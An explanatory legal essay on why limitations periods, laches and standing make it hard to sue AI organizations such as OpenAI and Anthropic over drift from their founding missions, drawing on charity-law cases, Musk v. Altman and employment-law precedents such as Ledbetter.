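# Why legal deadlines make mission drift in AI organizations hard to challenge in court

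## What a founding mission legally requires, and what counts as drift

Mission drift is an organization's departure from its founding purpose through a series of small steps. The familiar examples come from charities, such as a hospital that shrinks into a chain of clinics or a college that slowly stops teaching the subject it opened to teach. The same worry now applies to companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and now has a large commercial business. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, is a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter.

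People who believe an AI organization has departed from its mission sometimes ask a court to order it to return. They can succeed only if the mission was a legal duty, which many missions never were, and if someone with the right to sue does so before the legal deadline.

### Drift and what resembles it

A sudden conversion, such as a charity's sale of its hospital to a company, happens in one dated transaction. Twenty years of drift may have the same result, but a conversion leaves a contract to read and a day on which people could learn of it. Often an official is notified beforehand. In Massachusetts, a charity must give the state's attorney general 30 days' written notice before it disposes of all or substantially all of its property, if the disposal will materially change what the charity does. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office expects this notice when a charity is disposing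 of more than 75 percent of its assets, according to *Attorney General Guidelines on Notice Requirements of G.L. c. 180, §8A(c)*. A charity that disposed of a tenth of its assets at a time might never cross that threshold. The office does ask charities to write in informally about smaller but significant disposals, and it warns that some of those need a court's approval anyway.

An organization can also change its purpose openly and lawfully. The Massachusetts statute *Amendment or restatement of articles of organization* lets a charity amend its purposes by a two-thirds vote of its voting members. Money that donors gave for the old purpose is harder to redirect. A court can do so under a doctrine called cy pres (from the French for "as near as possible") when the old purpose has become impossible, impracticable or illegal. Drift occurs when an organization's activities change without such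 a vote or petition, while its governing documents stay the same.

A charity can change its methods and still serve the same purpose. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office sees no material change when a school sells its building and goes on teaching substantially the same community at another address. But it considers the change material when a charity sells its affordable apartments and uses the money for grants to other nonprofits, because the charity has turned from providing a service to funding others.

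For an AI laboratory, the line between method and purpose is less clear. OpenAI's founders wrote that it would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit", meaning it would try to let anyone use and modify its work. A laboratory that stops publishing has changed its method if open publication was only a means of benefiting the public, but it has started to leave its mission if publication was part of the purpose. Elon Musk, a co-founder and early donor who later sued OpenAI, argued that openness was part of the purpose. In its pretrial order in *Musk v. Altman* (2026), the federal court left it to the trial to settle whether Musk had made openness a condition of his donations.

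### Where an enforceable duty comes from

The oldest source of a legally binding mission is the charitable trust, in which property is held under a legal duty to use it for a stated charitable purpose. Creating one requires property, a settlor (the person who gives the property) who shows an intention to create a trust, and a charitable purpose. Most of the argument is over the purpose. Under the Restatement (Third) of Trusts, a summary of American trust law that courts often follow, a gift to an institution for its general purposes creates no trust, but a gift to the same institution "to support medical research" does. OpenAI argued that Musk had given for its general purposes. The court in *Musk v. Altman* answered that a donor's purpose can be specific even when it matches what the institution already does, as when someone gives to a research hospital for medical research.

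A restricted gift is a donation that the recipient may use only for the purpose the donor specified. The same order describes a 2005 California case, *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation*, in which a donor endowed a professorship in cardiothoracic surgery to support basic science research. If the university failed to meet the conditions, the money was to go to another medical school. The donor sued, claiming that the university had not appointed a qualified professor, and the appeals court let the suit proceed. A restriction like this can be very precise, but it covers only the donated money, so the rest of the university could have changed completely without breaking the terms of the gift.

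A nonprofit corporation states its purpose in the articles of incorporation it files with the state. This purposes clause is a broader commitment than a donor's condition on a gift. In California, it puts all the assets of a purely charitable corporation under a charitable trust, even if no donor attached a condition.

Founders and donors can also secure a promise by contract. To enforce it, they must prove what the parties agreed, and informal understandings between founders are poor evidence. Musk first claimed that the parties' conduct had created an implied contract. In October 2025 he replaced that claim with one for unjust enrichment, alleging that OpenAI had unfairly kept a benefit. OpenAI's 2016 application for tax exemption had disclosed no agreement with Musk.

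The newest form is the charter of a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to sell shares to the public, lists what its directors must weigh: the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in the charter. This duty to balance is weaker than a trustee's duty. A director who gives the mission real weight, but profit somewhat more, has probably complied, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the balance. Not For Private Gain, an advocacy group, raised this objection to OpenAI's restructuring plans in 2025. OpenAI's old structure ranked commercial interests below the mission, but the group argued that a PBC would by default have no enforceable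 obligation to put the mission first. A charter can depart from that default, and OpenAI said before the restructuring that its PBC's charter and governance would require the mission to guide safety decisions.

A mission statement on a website usually lacks this backing. Nobody has handed over property on its terms or bargained for it, and management can rewrite it without a vote or a filing. The California Supreme Court took a strict view of what counts in *Pacific Home v. County of Los Angeles*, a dispute about a tax exemption for a charity that ran homes for the aged. The court looked at the powers in the charity's articles to decide whether its assets were permanently dedicated to exempt purposes, and called its past and present use of the property "wholly immaterial". Public statements have some legal weight when an organization uses them to raise money. They can help show what a donor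 understood the gift to be for, and they helped the attorney general in the first of the hospital cases below.

### Two hospitals that changed course

*Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger*, a California Court of Appeal decision, concerned a Los Angeles hospital dating from 1927. In April 1971 its board approved leasing the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years, with options for 20 more. The rent was at least $800,000 a year, rising to $1 million after two years. The board planned to spend a substantial part of it on free clinics for poor people in east and south central Los Angeles. When the attorney general objected, the hospital asked a court to declare the lease valid and won at trial.

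The appeals court reversed. The articles of incorporation described a hospital in almost every clause and never mentioned clinics. One clause dealt with how to spend the hospital's revenue, which made sense only if the hospital was going to continue. The corporation had run a hospital continuously for 44 years, and its clinic was inside the hospital and drew on the hospital's resources. It had also told the tax authorities that its business was running a hospital, and had asked the public for money on that basis. The judges were willing to assume that free clinics were an equally worthy use of the money, but the question was what the articles authorized. The corporation could keep the hospital and its assets, or give up the hospital and surrender the assets to the successors named in its articles, the first of which was a hospital in Santa Barbara.

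The court relied on *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons*, a 1964 California Supreme Court decision. The college had taught osteopathy since 1914, and in about 1961 its trustees decided to turn it into a conventional medical school. The judges in that case also let a challenge go forward without asking which kind of medicine was better.

Each institution made one large decision rather than drifting. The rule that the California Court of Appeal applied works well for such decisions but badly for slow change. The court said the corporation could spend some of its assets on things other than a hospital, as it already had, but could not cease to perform its primary purpose. If the board had instead closed one ward a year and moved the savings into clinics, no single closure would have ended the hospital, and a court could not tell from the rule which closure was the breach. A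 vaguer purpose makes a breach even harder to identify. A judge can see whether a hospital is open, but OpenAI's founding purpose was to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", which describes a great many organizations, including some very commercial ones.

*Attorney General v. Hahnemann Hospital* (1986), a decision of the Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, shows how far a board can escape a charity's founding mission by amending its purposes clause. Hahnemann began in 1892 as a corporation to run a hospital on the principles of homeopathy. It built one only in 1939 and 1940, with money from a trust that the donor Mary Ida Converse had set up. In the 1980s its board agreed to sell the hospital to a for-profit company and turn the charity into a grant-maker. On September 18, 1985, with the case already in court, the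 board added new purposes, among them "any activity that promotes the health of the general public".

The attorney general argued that a charity may amend its purposes only in ways that further its dominant charitable purpose. The judges found no such limit in the statute and told him to raise the issue with the legislature. But they held that the amendment did not let the hospital spend money it already had on the new purpose. Hahnemann had incorporated the terms of the Converse trust into its by-laws and promised never to depart from them, and all donors before the amendment had given under that promise. The hospital therefore could not use sale proceeds traceable to the Converse money, or to unrestricted gifts made before September 18, 1985, for the broad new purpose. It could use unrestricted gifts made after that date if the new purpose was otherwise valid.

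It is unclear how far this protects donors to other charities. The court based its holding on the by-law promise and on what it called the "unique, intertwined relationship" between the hospital and the trust. It also rejected the idea that charities in general can free their existing funds for new purposes by rewriting their charters, and quoted the attorney general's remark that people who give to a home for abandoned animals do not expect a later board to take up vivisection. But the holding did not depend on that passage, so later courts need not follow it. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office takes the stricter view that charities need a court's approval if they sell their assets, change their activities and want to spend the proceeds on materially different work.

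By 1974 at the latest, Hahnemann's by-laws allowed the hospital to practice orthodox medicine as well as homeopathy, a change that was not among the questions before the court. The founders had specified homeopathy, much as the founders of the college in *Holt* had specified osteopathy, and the college's switch led to a lawsuit. Two cases prove little, and the Converse trust itself allowed some retreat from strict homeopathy. Still, the attorney general went to court over Hahnemann's sale, not its change in medicine. In both hospital cases, the attorney general had a single transaction to object to and the hospital itself wanted a ruling, so neither court had to consider whether a challenge came too late.

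### The present structures of OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI is now a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, that controls a for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC. According to OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone*, both have the mission of ensuring that artificial general intelligence (AI that roughly matches human ability across all kinds of tasks) benefits all of humanity. When the reorganization closed in October 2025, the Foundation held 26 percent of the company and Microsoft held 27 percent, according to Murray and Andhov (2026), in *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. The Foundation also has approval rights over safety decisions, including the power to halt a model's release. Only its board can appoint the company's directors, though Not For Private Gain notes that others can also remove them.

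Anthropic is a Delaware PBC whose charter names its public benefit as developing and maintaining advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Its shares have traded on the Nasdaq since November 2026, as Revell (2026) reported in *Anthropic makes stock market debut*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees, generally elects a majority of the board, while a company owned by the co-founders has 50.1 percent of the votes on general stockholder matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the share-sale document as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

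### Three obstacles to a lawsuit

Even when a mission is legally binding, a challenger must sue before the deadline, show that any delay does not bar the claim, and be someone the law allows to sue.

The deadline is the limitations period, the time a statute allows for filing a claim. Suppose a donor learns in 2019 that a charity has moved its research into a company, and sues in 2024 under a three-year period. The donor loses, and no court decides whether the move was wrong. Musk's suit against OpenAI ended in much the same way in May 2026. Murray and Andhov describe the verdict as being about timing and not about purpose.

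Even without a fixed deadline, a defense called laches can bar a claim if the claimant waited unreasonably and the wait harmed the defendant. For example, graduates of a music college might watch it turn into a business school over twenty years, while it hires new staff and borrows money for new buildings. If they then ask a judge to restore the music college, the judge may refuse because undoing the change would now do too much damage.

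Standing is a person's legal right to bring a particular claim. In *Holt*, the California Supreme Court repeated its earlier rule that only someone with a definite interest in a trust's property, such as a trustee, can object to what happens to it. A neighbor could not have sued over the lease just because she had relied on Queen of Angels for treatment all her life, even if she had acted promptly.

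## When the time to sue begins

A limitations period starts when a claim accrues. Under the California Supreme Court's *Norgart v. Upjohn Co.* (1999), a claim accrues when all of its elements exist. For a breach of trust, the elements are roughly a duty, a breach of that duty and the resulting harm, so the period starts when the last of these occurs. Suppose a donor gives a museum money to keep a collection on display. In January the museum's board decides to look for a buyer, and in June it sells the collection. The donor's claim over the sale accrues in June, because the board could still change its mind while it was looking for a buyer. When an organization drifts from its mission, there may be no event like the sale that completes a claim.

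California law has mattered most in the AI litigation so far. In *Musk v. Altman*, OpenAI argued that California's statute on who may sue over a charity's assets did not apply to its nonprofit, which is a Delaware corporation. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected that argument in her pretrial *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026) because OpenAI had built up its charitable assets and done most of its work in California.

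A strict last-element rule would be hard on people who had no way of knowing about a wrong, so courts add the discovery rule, which postpones accrual until the claimant discovers the claim or has reason to discover it. The rule can delay the start of the period but can't move it to before the claim is complete. If a donor begins to worry in 2018 about a breach that the charity commits only in 2021, the period doesn't start in 2018. But the discovery rule probably won't delay the start past 2021 either, because someone who was already worried has little excuse for missing the breach when it happened.

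A person who has reason to suspect a wrong is on "inquiry notice." From then on she has to investigate, and courts treat her as knowing whatever a reasonable investigation would have found. She can be on inquiry notice without knowing which law the defendant broke, or even who the defendant is.

### How much suspicion is enough

The leading case on suspicion is the California Supreme Court's *Jolly v. Eli Lilly & Co* (1988). Christine Jolly's mother had taken DES, a synthetic hormone, to prevent a miscarriage. Jolly learned of this in 1972, when doctors found she had a precancerous condition, and in 1978 she had major surgery to remove a malignancy. She tried to find out which company had made the drug, but the doctor who prescribed it had died, the pharmacist could not remember the brand, and hundreds of companies had made DES from the same formula. In March 1980 the court decided in another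 case that a woman in her position could sue the companies that had made a substantial share of the drug. The limitations period was one year, and Jolly sued almost a year after that decision.

An appeals court had let Jolly's case continue, reasoning that the period could not start until she knew, or should have known, facts showing that a manufacturer had done something wrong. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed, holding that the period starts when a plaintiff suspects, or should suspect, that someone has wronged her, in the everyday sense of the word. Jolly had testified that by 1978 she felt someone had done something wrong to her and that she deserved compensation. She did not need evidence to sue, because parties gather much of their evidence after filing. The court said that a plaintiff who is suspicious must look for the facts herself.

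The law had been against Jolly until 1980, but the court also refused to give her extra time for that reason. It relied on the case of Professor Monroe, who had lost his job at a California state college for refusing to take a loyalty oath. He did not sue at first because the court had upheld the oath in 1952. When the court struck the oath down in 1967, he sued for back pay, but his claim was too late. Donors to charities face the same problem. The Restatement's 1959 edition said that the settlor of a charitable trust could not sue to enforce it, and the current edition says that the settlor can. A donor who held off because of the old rule gets no extra time from the new one.

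*Jolly* is a poor fit for mission drift. By 1978 the plaintiff had certainly suffered an injury and had little doubt about its cause, whereas a donor who watches an organization change gradually may not know whether anything wrong has happened. If a court applies the *Jolly* test without first asking when the breach was complete, the most attentive donors will lose their claims first. If a donor sends an angry email in the first year of the drift and sues in the sixth, the defendant will produce the email, which is good evidence that the donor was already suspicious when they wrote it.

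The California Supreme Court's *Fox v. Ethicon Endo-Surgery* (2005) gives claimants more time to sue. Brandi Fox had a gastric bypass operation in April 1999, after which fluid leaked from her intestine. In June 2000 she sued the surgeon and the hospitals for malpractice. In August 2001 the surgeon testified that he had used an Ethicon stapler and had known staplers of this type to cause leaks. Fox added Ethicon to her suit that November, more than two and a half years after the operation. The time limit was again one year. The trial court dismissed the claim against Ethicon, reasoning that the time to sue every possible defendant starts once a patient suspects negligence.

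The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning. If a reasonable investigation would have revealed one kind of wrongdoing but not another, the period for suing over the second does not start until the plaintiff could have discovered the facts behind it. The judges did not want to push people into suing before they had evidence, partly because courts can penalize plaintiffs who file baseless claims. But the plaintiff must state when and how she discovered the claim and why she could not have discovered it earlier with reasonable diligence. The judges sent Fox back to plead those facts and expressed no opinion on whether she could prove them.

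A donor may find these details hard to supply, because the belief that a charity has left its purpose can form over five years, with no decisive discovery on any one day. The parties will also disagree about how broadly to describe the wrong. Suppose a research charity forms a company in 2019 and secretly gives it the charity's patents in 2021. A donor who disliked the company in 2019 already suspected the wrong if it is described as "turning the charity into a business", but if the wrong is giving away the patents, no investigation in 2019 could have revealed it. *Fox* supports the narrower description when the later wrong is of a "wholly different sort". But the court also said that it asks only whether plaintiffs had reason to suspect "a type of wrongdoing", so a defendant will argue that all the drift is one type of wrongdoing.

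### Concealment

If a defendant hides a wrong, the time during which the deception worked does not count toward the deadline to sue. This doctrine, called fraudulent concealment, overlaps with the discovery rule. Under both, time starts to count when the claimant discovers the wrong or reasonably should have. Unlike the discovery rule, fraudulent concealment also depends on the defendant's conduct. Trustees and other fiduciaries (people with a legal duty to act in someone else's interest) often have to disclose important facts, so their silence can amount to concealment where a stranger's would not.

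Drift often takes place in public, which makes concealment hard to prove. But an organization can announce each step truthfully and still leave out the terms that made the step important. Musk argued that OpenAI did this, calling its public disclosures about its new company "bare bones". He said they hid how little the profit cap would limit investors, and how much of the nonprofit's intellectual property and staff had moved to the company. The pretrial order treated this as part of a factual dispute for trial. The argument is reasonable in principle, because someone who hears that a charity has formed a subsidiary has not necessarily learned that the charity has transferred nearly all its assets and staff to it. It is weaker when it comes from a donor who knew the subsidiary existed and had the standing and the lawyers to demand its terms, because that donor may already have been on inquiry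 notice of what the terms would show.

### California's periods for private claims

The length of the period depends on the legal claim, and the same drift can support several claims.

| Claim | Period | Code of Civil Procedure | Usual starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud | 3 years | § 338(d) | Discovery of the facts that make up the fraud |
| Breach of fiduciary duty | 4 years, or 3 if the claim is at heart one of fraud | § 343, or § 338(d) | Breach, or discovery if later |
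| Quasi-contract, including unjust enrichment | 2 years | § 339 | Last element, or discovery if later |
| Written contract | 4 years | § 337 | Breach |
| Oral contract | 2 years | § 339 | Breach |

The two contract periods come from CaseFox's *Statute of Limitations*, a list of California deadlines. The four years for fiduciary breach come from a catch-all section for claims with no period of their own. California's model jury instruction, *CACI No. 4120. Affirmative Defense* (2007), only assumes that this section applies. *Dilonell v. Bua*, a 2020 appeals decision quoted by the legal research service Alexi, sets the limit at four years, or three when the core of the complaint is fraud. A donor who accuses a charity's directors of deceit may therefore have a year less to sue. The accusation gains her little, because the jury instruction already allows for late discovery in an ordinary fiduciary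 case.

The table doesn't list breach of a charitable trust, and the right period for a private claim is open to dispute. At the *Musk v. Altman* trial it was three years, according to the legal website FindLaw, compared with two for unjust enrichment. But a claim that directors misused charitable assets without deceiving anyone looks like an ordinary breach of fiduciary duty, which would give it four years. Section 16460 of the Probate Code, which has its own limitations rule for breach of trust, may also apply. In *Klein v. Hughes* (2021), the California Court of Appeal used that section to bar a beneficiary's claims against former trustees, but the case involved a family trust with a named beneficiary, so it's a doubtful guide to a donor's claim against a charity. This dispute doesn't affect the state's attorney general, who has ten years to sue under Government Code section 12596.

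### The older rule for trusts

Trust law has an older rule that can favor claimants much more. A trustee is supposed to hold the property, so a beneficiary who sees the trustee holding it has no reason to think anything is wrong. The time limit therefore does not start until the trustee openly refuses to honor the trust (called repudiation) and the beneficiary learns of the refusal.

In an 1889 California Supreme Court case, a mother held a fund in trust for the plaintiffs. The defendants used the money to buy land and put the title in the name of someone who had no share in the fund. The plaintiffs said the defendants had acknowledged their rights until less than sixty days before the suit. The defendants argued that the claim was too late, but the court said that time runs only from a clear repudiation and that buying land with the money had not changed the character of the trust. Alexi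 also quotes *Ehret v. Ichioka* (1967), which involved a trustee who had never repudiated his duties. The court held that the period began when he died in 1960, so a suit filed in 1962 was in time under the California statute.

In *Brainard v. Jones*, a notice signed by the trustee's lawyer was enough to repudiate the trust. For a resulting trust, which a court infers from the circumstances of a transfer, repudiation usually happens when the beneficiary makes a demand and the trustee refuses. Under *Carpenter v. Carpenter* (2018), quoted in Alexi's *What is the applicable statute of limitations*, time starts to run only after such a demand, and the beneficiary then has four years to sue.

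An organization that changes its work a little and reaffirms its mission every year never openly refuses to follow that mission. On the wording of these cases, it never repudiates the trust, so the period for enforcing the trust never starts. A court could decide that the trustees' conduct had gone far enough to amount to a refusal, whatever they were saying, but it would then have to choose the date when the period began.

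If the period to sue began only when a trustee repudiated the trust, people who challenge drift would have a large advantage, but there are good reasons to doubt that they can rely on this rule. In *Rafferty v. Mitchell*, a California Court of Appeal decision from the 1930s, the judges called repudiation the general rule and explained that it starts the period because it gives the beneficiary a right to sue, so anything else that gives her that right starts the period too. A trustee who openly spends restricted money on the wrong thing has committed a breach that the beneficiary can sue over at once. On the *Rafferty* reasoning, time runs on that breach even if the trustee keeps saying he is loyal to the trust. The repudiation rule would then mainly protect a beneficiary who had no earlier ground for complaint, and a donor who says the charity has been breaking its promises for years is not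 in that position.

Long silence can also count against a beneficiary while the trust continues. In *Knapp v. Knapp*, the California Supreme Court said that the time to sue does not ordinarily start to run until a trust ends, because the trustee has a continuing duty to account for the property. But it contrasted this with the appellant's failure to take any steps in more than twenty years to challenge the accounting he received. Delay of that length also raises the separate defense of laches.

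It is also unclear who has to hear the repudiation when the trust is charitable. The cases above mostly involve private trusts, where a particular person was waiting for particular property. A charity's beneficiaries are the public, or a large part of it, and usually do not include the donor. If a charity's lawyer tells one donor that her condition does not bind the charity, that may start the time limit running on her claim but not on anyone else's.

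### A charity that holds back one paper

In 2016 a donor gives $2 million to the Alder Institute, an invented charity, on the written condition that it openly publish the research she pays for. In March 2018 Alder holds back one paper for six months, saying it wants to check whether the results are dangerous. In June 2019 it forms a company to raise money. In May 2021 it gives the company an exclusive license to the research, and the license forbids publication. In September 2023 it announces that it has stopped publishing altogether and that its mission has not changed. The donor sues in January 2025.

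The delay in 2018 is ambiguous. A laboratory might hold back a paper for six months because publishing it would be dangerous, or because it has just found a commercial use for the results. If the donor had sued that spring, Alder would have replied that it meant to publish in September, and she would have had no evidence to rebut this. A judge would probably have found no breach.

Now suppose that the donor wrote to a friend in March 2018 that Alder was "going commercial", and that a court starts a three-year period with that message. Her time to sue would run out in March 2021, before she had a claim, because Alder did not clearly break her condition until it granted the license two months later. The last-element rule is supposed to prevent this, but a jury that knows what happened later can easily mistake an early suspicion for knowledge of the whole story.

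A similar problem arises if the period for an unjust enrichment claim runs from the donor's last payment. OpenAI (2025) argued in its motion for summary judgment that a quasi-contract claim based on payments accrues no later than the last of them. Under that rule, the Alder donor's two years ended in 2018. A charity could take a large gift, wait two years and then break the condition without facing this kind of claim. Gonzalez Rogers declined to decide the point against Musk before trial, because the parties also disagreed about when he had discovered the alleged wrong.

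On the other hand, the period should not be treated as never having started just because Alder has always professed loyalty to its mission. Otherwise, the donor could wait until 2045 to sue. By then the people who wrote the 2018 safety review might be dead, and no one could establish whether it was honest. Alder would have hired researchers and signed contracts for 25 years without knowing whether a court would undo its structure. In *Jolly*, the California Supreme Court described protection from stale claims as the fundamental purpose of a limitations statute, and it would be odd if a charity lost that protection by repeating its mission statement.

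The best starting date is probably May 2021, or the date on which the donor could first have found out about the license if Alder kept it secret. If she could have found out at once, her suit is eight months late under a three-year period and four months early under a four-year one, so the dispute over which period governs a charitable trust would decide the case. (*Aryeh v. Canon*, on repeated breaches, may also let a claimant sue over the recent ones separately.)

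The donor's argument about timing also conflicts with her argument about the breach. To show that she sued in time, she has to place the breach late and treat the steps before 2021 as harmless or at least unclear. But to win at trial she wants to show a long retreat from openness, which means that the early steps were serious. Alder can use either argument against the other. Someone who challenges a single sale does not face this problem, because the same event proves the breach and dates it.

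### Reassurances from a fiduciary

California courts expect less vigilance from someone who deals with a fiduciary, because people are entitled to trust a fiduciary to some extent. Facts that would require a stranger to investigate may not require a beneficiary to. This protection weakens once the beneficiary has real grounds for suspicion, but courts have not fixed a point at which it ends.

Musk's case shows how reassurances can help a claim reach trial. He testified that he began to suspect in 2017 that Altman and Brockman were tricking him. They then told him that they wanted to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and he kept contributing. OpenAI argued that the time to sue could begin without actual knowledge, and that his testimony proved he should have investigated by September 2017. The judge declined to rule on that basis because a person can be suspicious and then reasonably accept an explanation.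 Juries normally decide when someone had notice of a fraud, and a defendant who wants a ruling before trial has an "extremely difficult burden", according to an older federal decision quoted in the pretrial order. At trial, the jury still found that Musk had sued too late.

Courts have been stricter with other claimants. In *Miller v. Bechtel*, which the California Supreme Court discussed in *Jolly*, a woman doubted her husband's valuation of his company stock when she signed their divorce agreement, but neither she nor her lawyer investigated it properly. When the stock sold years later for far more than he had stated, she sued him for fraud and lost, because her early doubts had put her on inquiry notice. The chief justice dissented, arguing that time should run only from the discovery of the facts. FindLaw's *California’s One Year Statute of Limitations* describes two cases in which courts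 held that women should have suspected their breast implants earlier, although one woman's doctor had told her that hers were safe. These two cases deserve less weight, because the California Supreme Court rejected the reasoning of one of them in *Fox*.

The content of the reassurance probably matters as well. If a charity tells a donor that its company holds no license to the charity's research, she can rely on that definite statement, and if it is false, she has good evidence of concealment. Reassurances about drift are usually vaguer. "We remain committed to our mission" describes an intention, and a later change of course does not prove that the statement was false when the organization made it. A donor who has only a statement like this will find it harder to explain why she stopped asking questions, especially after the organization announced something that seems to contradict it.

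A claimant is better off asking for the license or the accounts straight away. In a footnote to *Jolly*, the court left open the possibility that she can sue after the period has formally expired if she investigates promptly and sues as soon as she has the results.

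## One continuing breach or many separate ones

When an organization takes ten steps away from its mission over ten years, a court must decide whether those steps are one breach or ten before it can determine when the time to sue runs out.

A court can apply the limitations period to a series of steps in three ways. It can treat the first step as the whole wrong and the later ones as its consequences, so the period runs once, from the first step. It can find a continuing violation, which joins the steps into a single wrong and starts the period at the last step, so a timely suit reaches back to the first. Or it can apply separate accrual, which California courts call continuous accrual. Each breach then has its own period, and a suit reaches only the recent breaches. The discovery rule can postpone the start of the period under any of these approaches.

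### A copier company's monthly bills

The leading California case is the state Supreme Court's decision in *Aryeh v. Canon Business Solutions* (2013). Jamshid Aryeh ran a copy shop and leased copiers from Canon under agreements he signed in November 2001 and February 2002. His monthly rent covered a fixed number of copies, and he paid extra for any beyond that. He soon noticed that Canon's meter readings exceeded the number of copies he had made. When Canon did not respond to his complaints, he began keeping his own records. He concluded that Canon's employees had run at least 5,028 test copies during 17 service visits between February 2002 and November 2004, and that Canon had charged him for them.

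Aryeh sued in January 2008 under California's unfair competition law, which gives plaintiffs four years to sue. The trial court ruled that the four years began with the first violation, in 2002, and dismissed the case. The Court of Appeal agreed.

The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Canon had a duty not to put unfair charges in its monthly bills, and each bill could breach that duty again, so a separate four-year deadline to sue applied to each overcharge. Otherwise, a company that escaped suit over its first breach could repeat it indefinitely without being liable. The court added that a defendant who is still engaging in the disputed conduct has little claim to protection from old disputes.

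The court had already applied this rule in 1936, when it let a widow claim her current and future pension payments although she had missed the deadline for the earlier ones. In *Jones v. Tracy School District* (1980), an employee had been underpaid for six years because of her sex, and the court let her recover the lost wages for the last two.

The ruling let Aryeh claim only for charges from January 2004 onward. The last service visit in his complaint was in November 2004, so he had lost the chance to recover most of the overcharges before he sued. A continuing violation would have let him claim for all of them, but the court agreed with the lower courts that he didn't have one, because he could have sued over each overcharge separately and had recognized them as wrongful and recorded them since 2002.

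According to the same opinion, the continuing violation doctrine exists because minor wrongs can add up to a serious injury even when no single one of them would support a lawsuit. The court does not want people with such injuries to lose their claims because they can't say exactly when the harm became serious, or to sue over every slight for fear of missing a deadline. This describes mission drift well. But the court also said the doctrine may apply to a pattern of "reasonably frequent and similar acts", and gave a debt collector's harassment as its example. Forming a subsidiary, licensing research to it and ceasing to publish are three different acts, and years may separate them. A donor who has kept a file of complaints also risks looking like Aryeh, who knew all along that he had a claim.

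### Harassment and unequal pay

The best-known decisions on gradual wrongs come from federal employment law, partly because its deadlines are short. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, a worker must file a discrimination charge with the federal Equal Employment Opportunity Commission within 180 or 300 days, depending on the state.

Abner Morgan, a Black employee of the passenger railroad Amtrak, filed a charge in February 1995 over particular acts, such as a suspension and a refusal of training, and over racial harassment throughout his employment. An appeals court let him sue over old acts that were sufficiently related to recent ones. In *National Railroad Passenger Corporation v. Morgan* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed this for the harassment but not for the particular acts. A dismissal, a refusal to promote or a denied transfer is a "discrete act" with its own deadline,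 however closely related to other acts. A hostile work environment builds up through repeated conduct, and a single incident may not be unlawful on its own, so the whole series counts as one unlawful practice. A charge is in time if any act in the series falls within the filing period.

The court gave the example of an employee who suffers harassment on days 1 to 100 and again on day 401. She can recover for all of it, even if she knew by day 100 that she had a claim. But she can't rely on the day 401 incident to recover for the earlier harassment if that incident was unrelated, or if the employer's actions in between had ended the original hostile environment. An AI organization with a new board could similarly argue that the earlier board's departures from the mission were separate from any later ones.

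*Morgan* is more favorable than *Aryeh* to plaintiffs who notice a wrong early. Under *Morgan*, a harassment claim remains a single claim even if the employee knew about the harassment early on, while in *Aryeh* the customer's knowledge was one reason for refusing to find a continuing violation. A donor suing under California charity law faces *Aryeh*'s stricter rule. Most steps in a drift also look more like discrete acts than harassment, since boards usually vote on them and lawyers document them. But *Morgan* lets employees use acts that are too old to sue over as background evidence. If other courts take the same view, a donor can still describe the whole drift at trial, even if she can recover only for the most recent steps.

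Five years later the court heard a case that looked more like drift. Lilly Ledbetter worked at a Goodyear tire plant in Gadsden, Alabama, from 1979 to 1998, and by the end she was earning significantly less than any of her male colleagues. She blamed a long series of decisions, as the Congressional Research Service (2009) recounts. She said supervisors had given her poor evaluations because of her sex, the evaluations had held down her raises, and each small raise had become the starting point for the next. A jury agreed with her. But only decisions made after September 26, 1997, fell within the filing deadline. Two did, both denying her a raise, and an appeals court found too little evidence of bias in either.

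In *Ledbetter v. Goodyear Tire & Rubber Co.* (2007), Ledbetter argued that every smaller paycheck was a new act of discrimination. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this argument 5–4. It held that setting someone's pay is a discrete act, and that she should have filed a charge within 180 days of learning of each biased decision. A paycheck that merely applied an old decision, with no new intent to discriminate, did not start a new filing period.

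The majority relied on several earlier cases, of which *Lorance v. AT&T Technologies* (1989) is the closest to a corporate restructuring. In 1979 a new labor agreement changed how a plant calculated seniority for the well-paid job of tester. Several years later, the company laid off women who had too little seniority under the new rule. They said the rule was meant to protect men, but the court held that their time to bring a claim had started when the agreement was signed. The same problem can arise with the documents that set up a charity's subsidiary. A clause on investors' returns may do no visible damage until the company makes enough money for it to matter, which may take years. By then, a court that follows *Lorance* will say that donors should have objected when the charity signed it.

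In her *Ledbetter* dissent, The New York Times reported, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg argued that a worker can easily see that she has been fired or passed over, but unequal pay is often ambiguous. She said the court should therefore judge it by its cumulative effect, as it had judged harassment in *Morgan*. Congress soon overturned the result with the *Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act of 2009*, which treats each payment under a discriminatory decision as an unlawful practice. Mondaq's *Congress Passes Controversial Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act* explains that a worker can therefore file within 180 or 300 days of such a paycheck, however old the decision. Congress had already changed the rule in *Lorance*, but only for seniority systems. Neither change covers charities, so a charity can still rely on the reasoning in *Ledbetter* and *Lorance*.

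That reasoning should not help much in California. Ledbetter lost largely because her kind of claim requires proof of intent, and the people who issued her recent paychecks did not intend to discriminate. A donor who claims that a charity misspent restricted money does not have to show that anyone meant harm, so the latest payment can be a complete breach by itself. California precedent on unequal pay also favors the donor. The employee in *Jones* had much the same complaint as Ledbetter and recovered two years of lost wages.

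### Ten steps in ten years

Suppose a charity holds $120 million that donors gave for open research. On June 30 of each year for ten years, its board votes to give $10 million to a company that keeps its research secret. A donor who has known about every payment sues on December 31 of the tenth year, and the limitations period is three years.

| How the court dates the wrong | Last day to sue | Payments the suit can reach | Most the charity could get back |
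|---|---|---|---|
| One act at the first step | June 30, year four | None | Nothing |
| Separate accrual | Three years after each payment | Years eight, nine and ten | $30 million |
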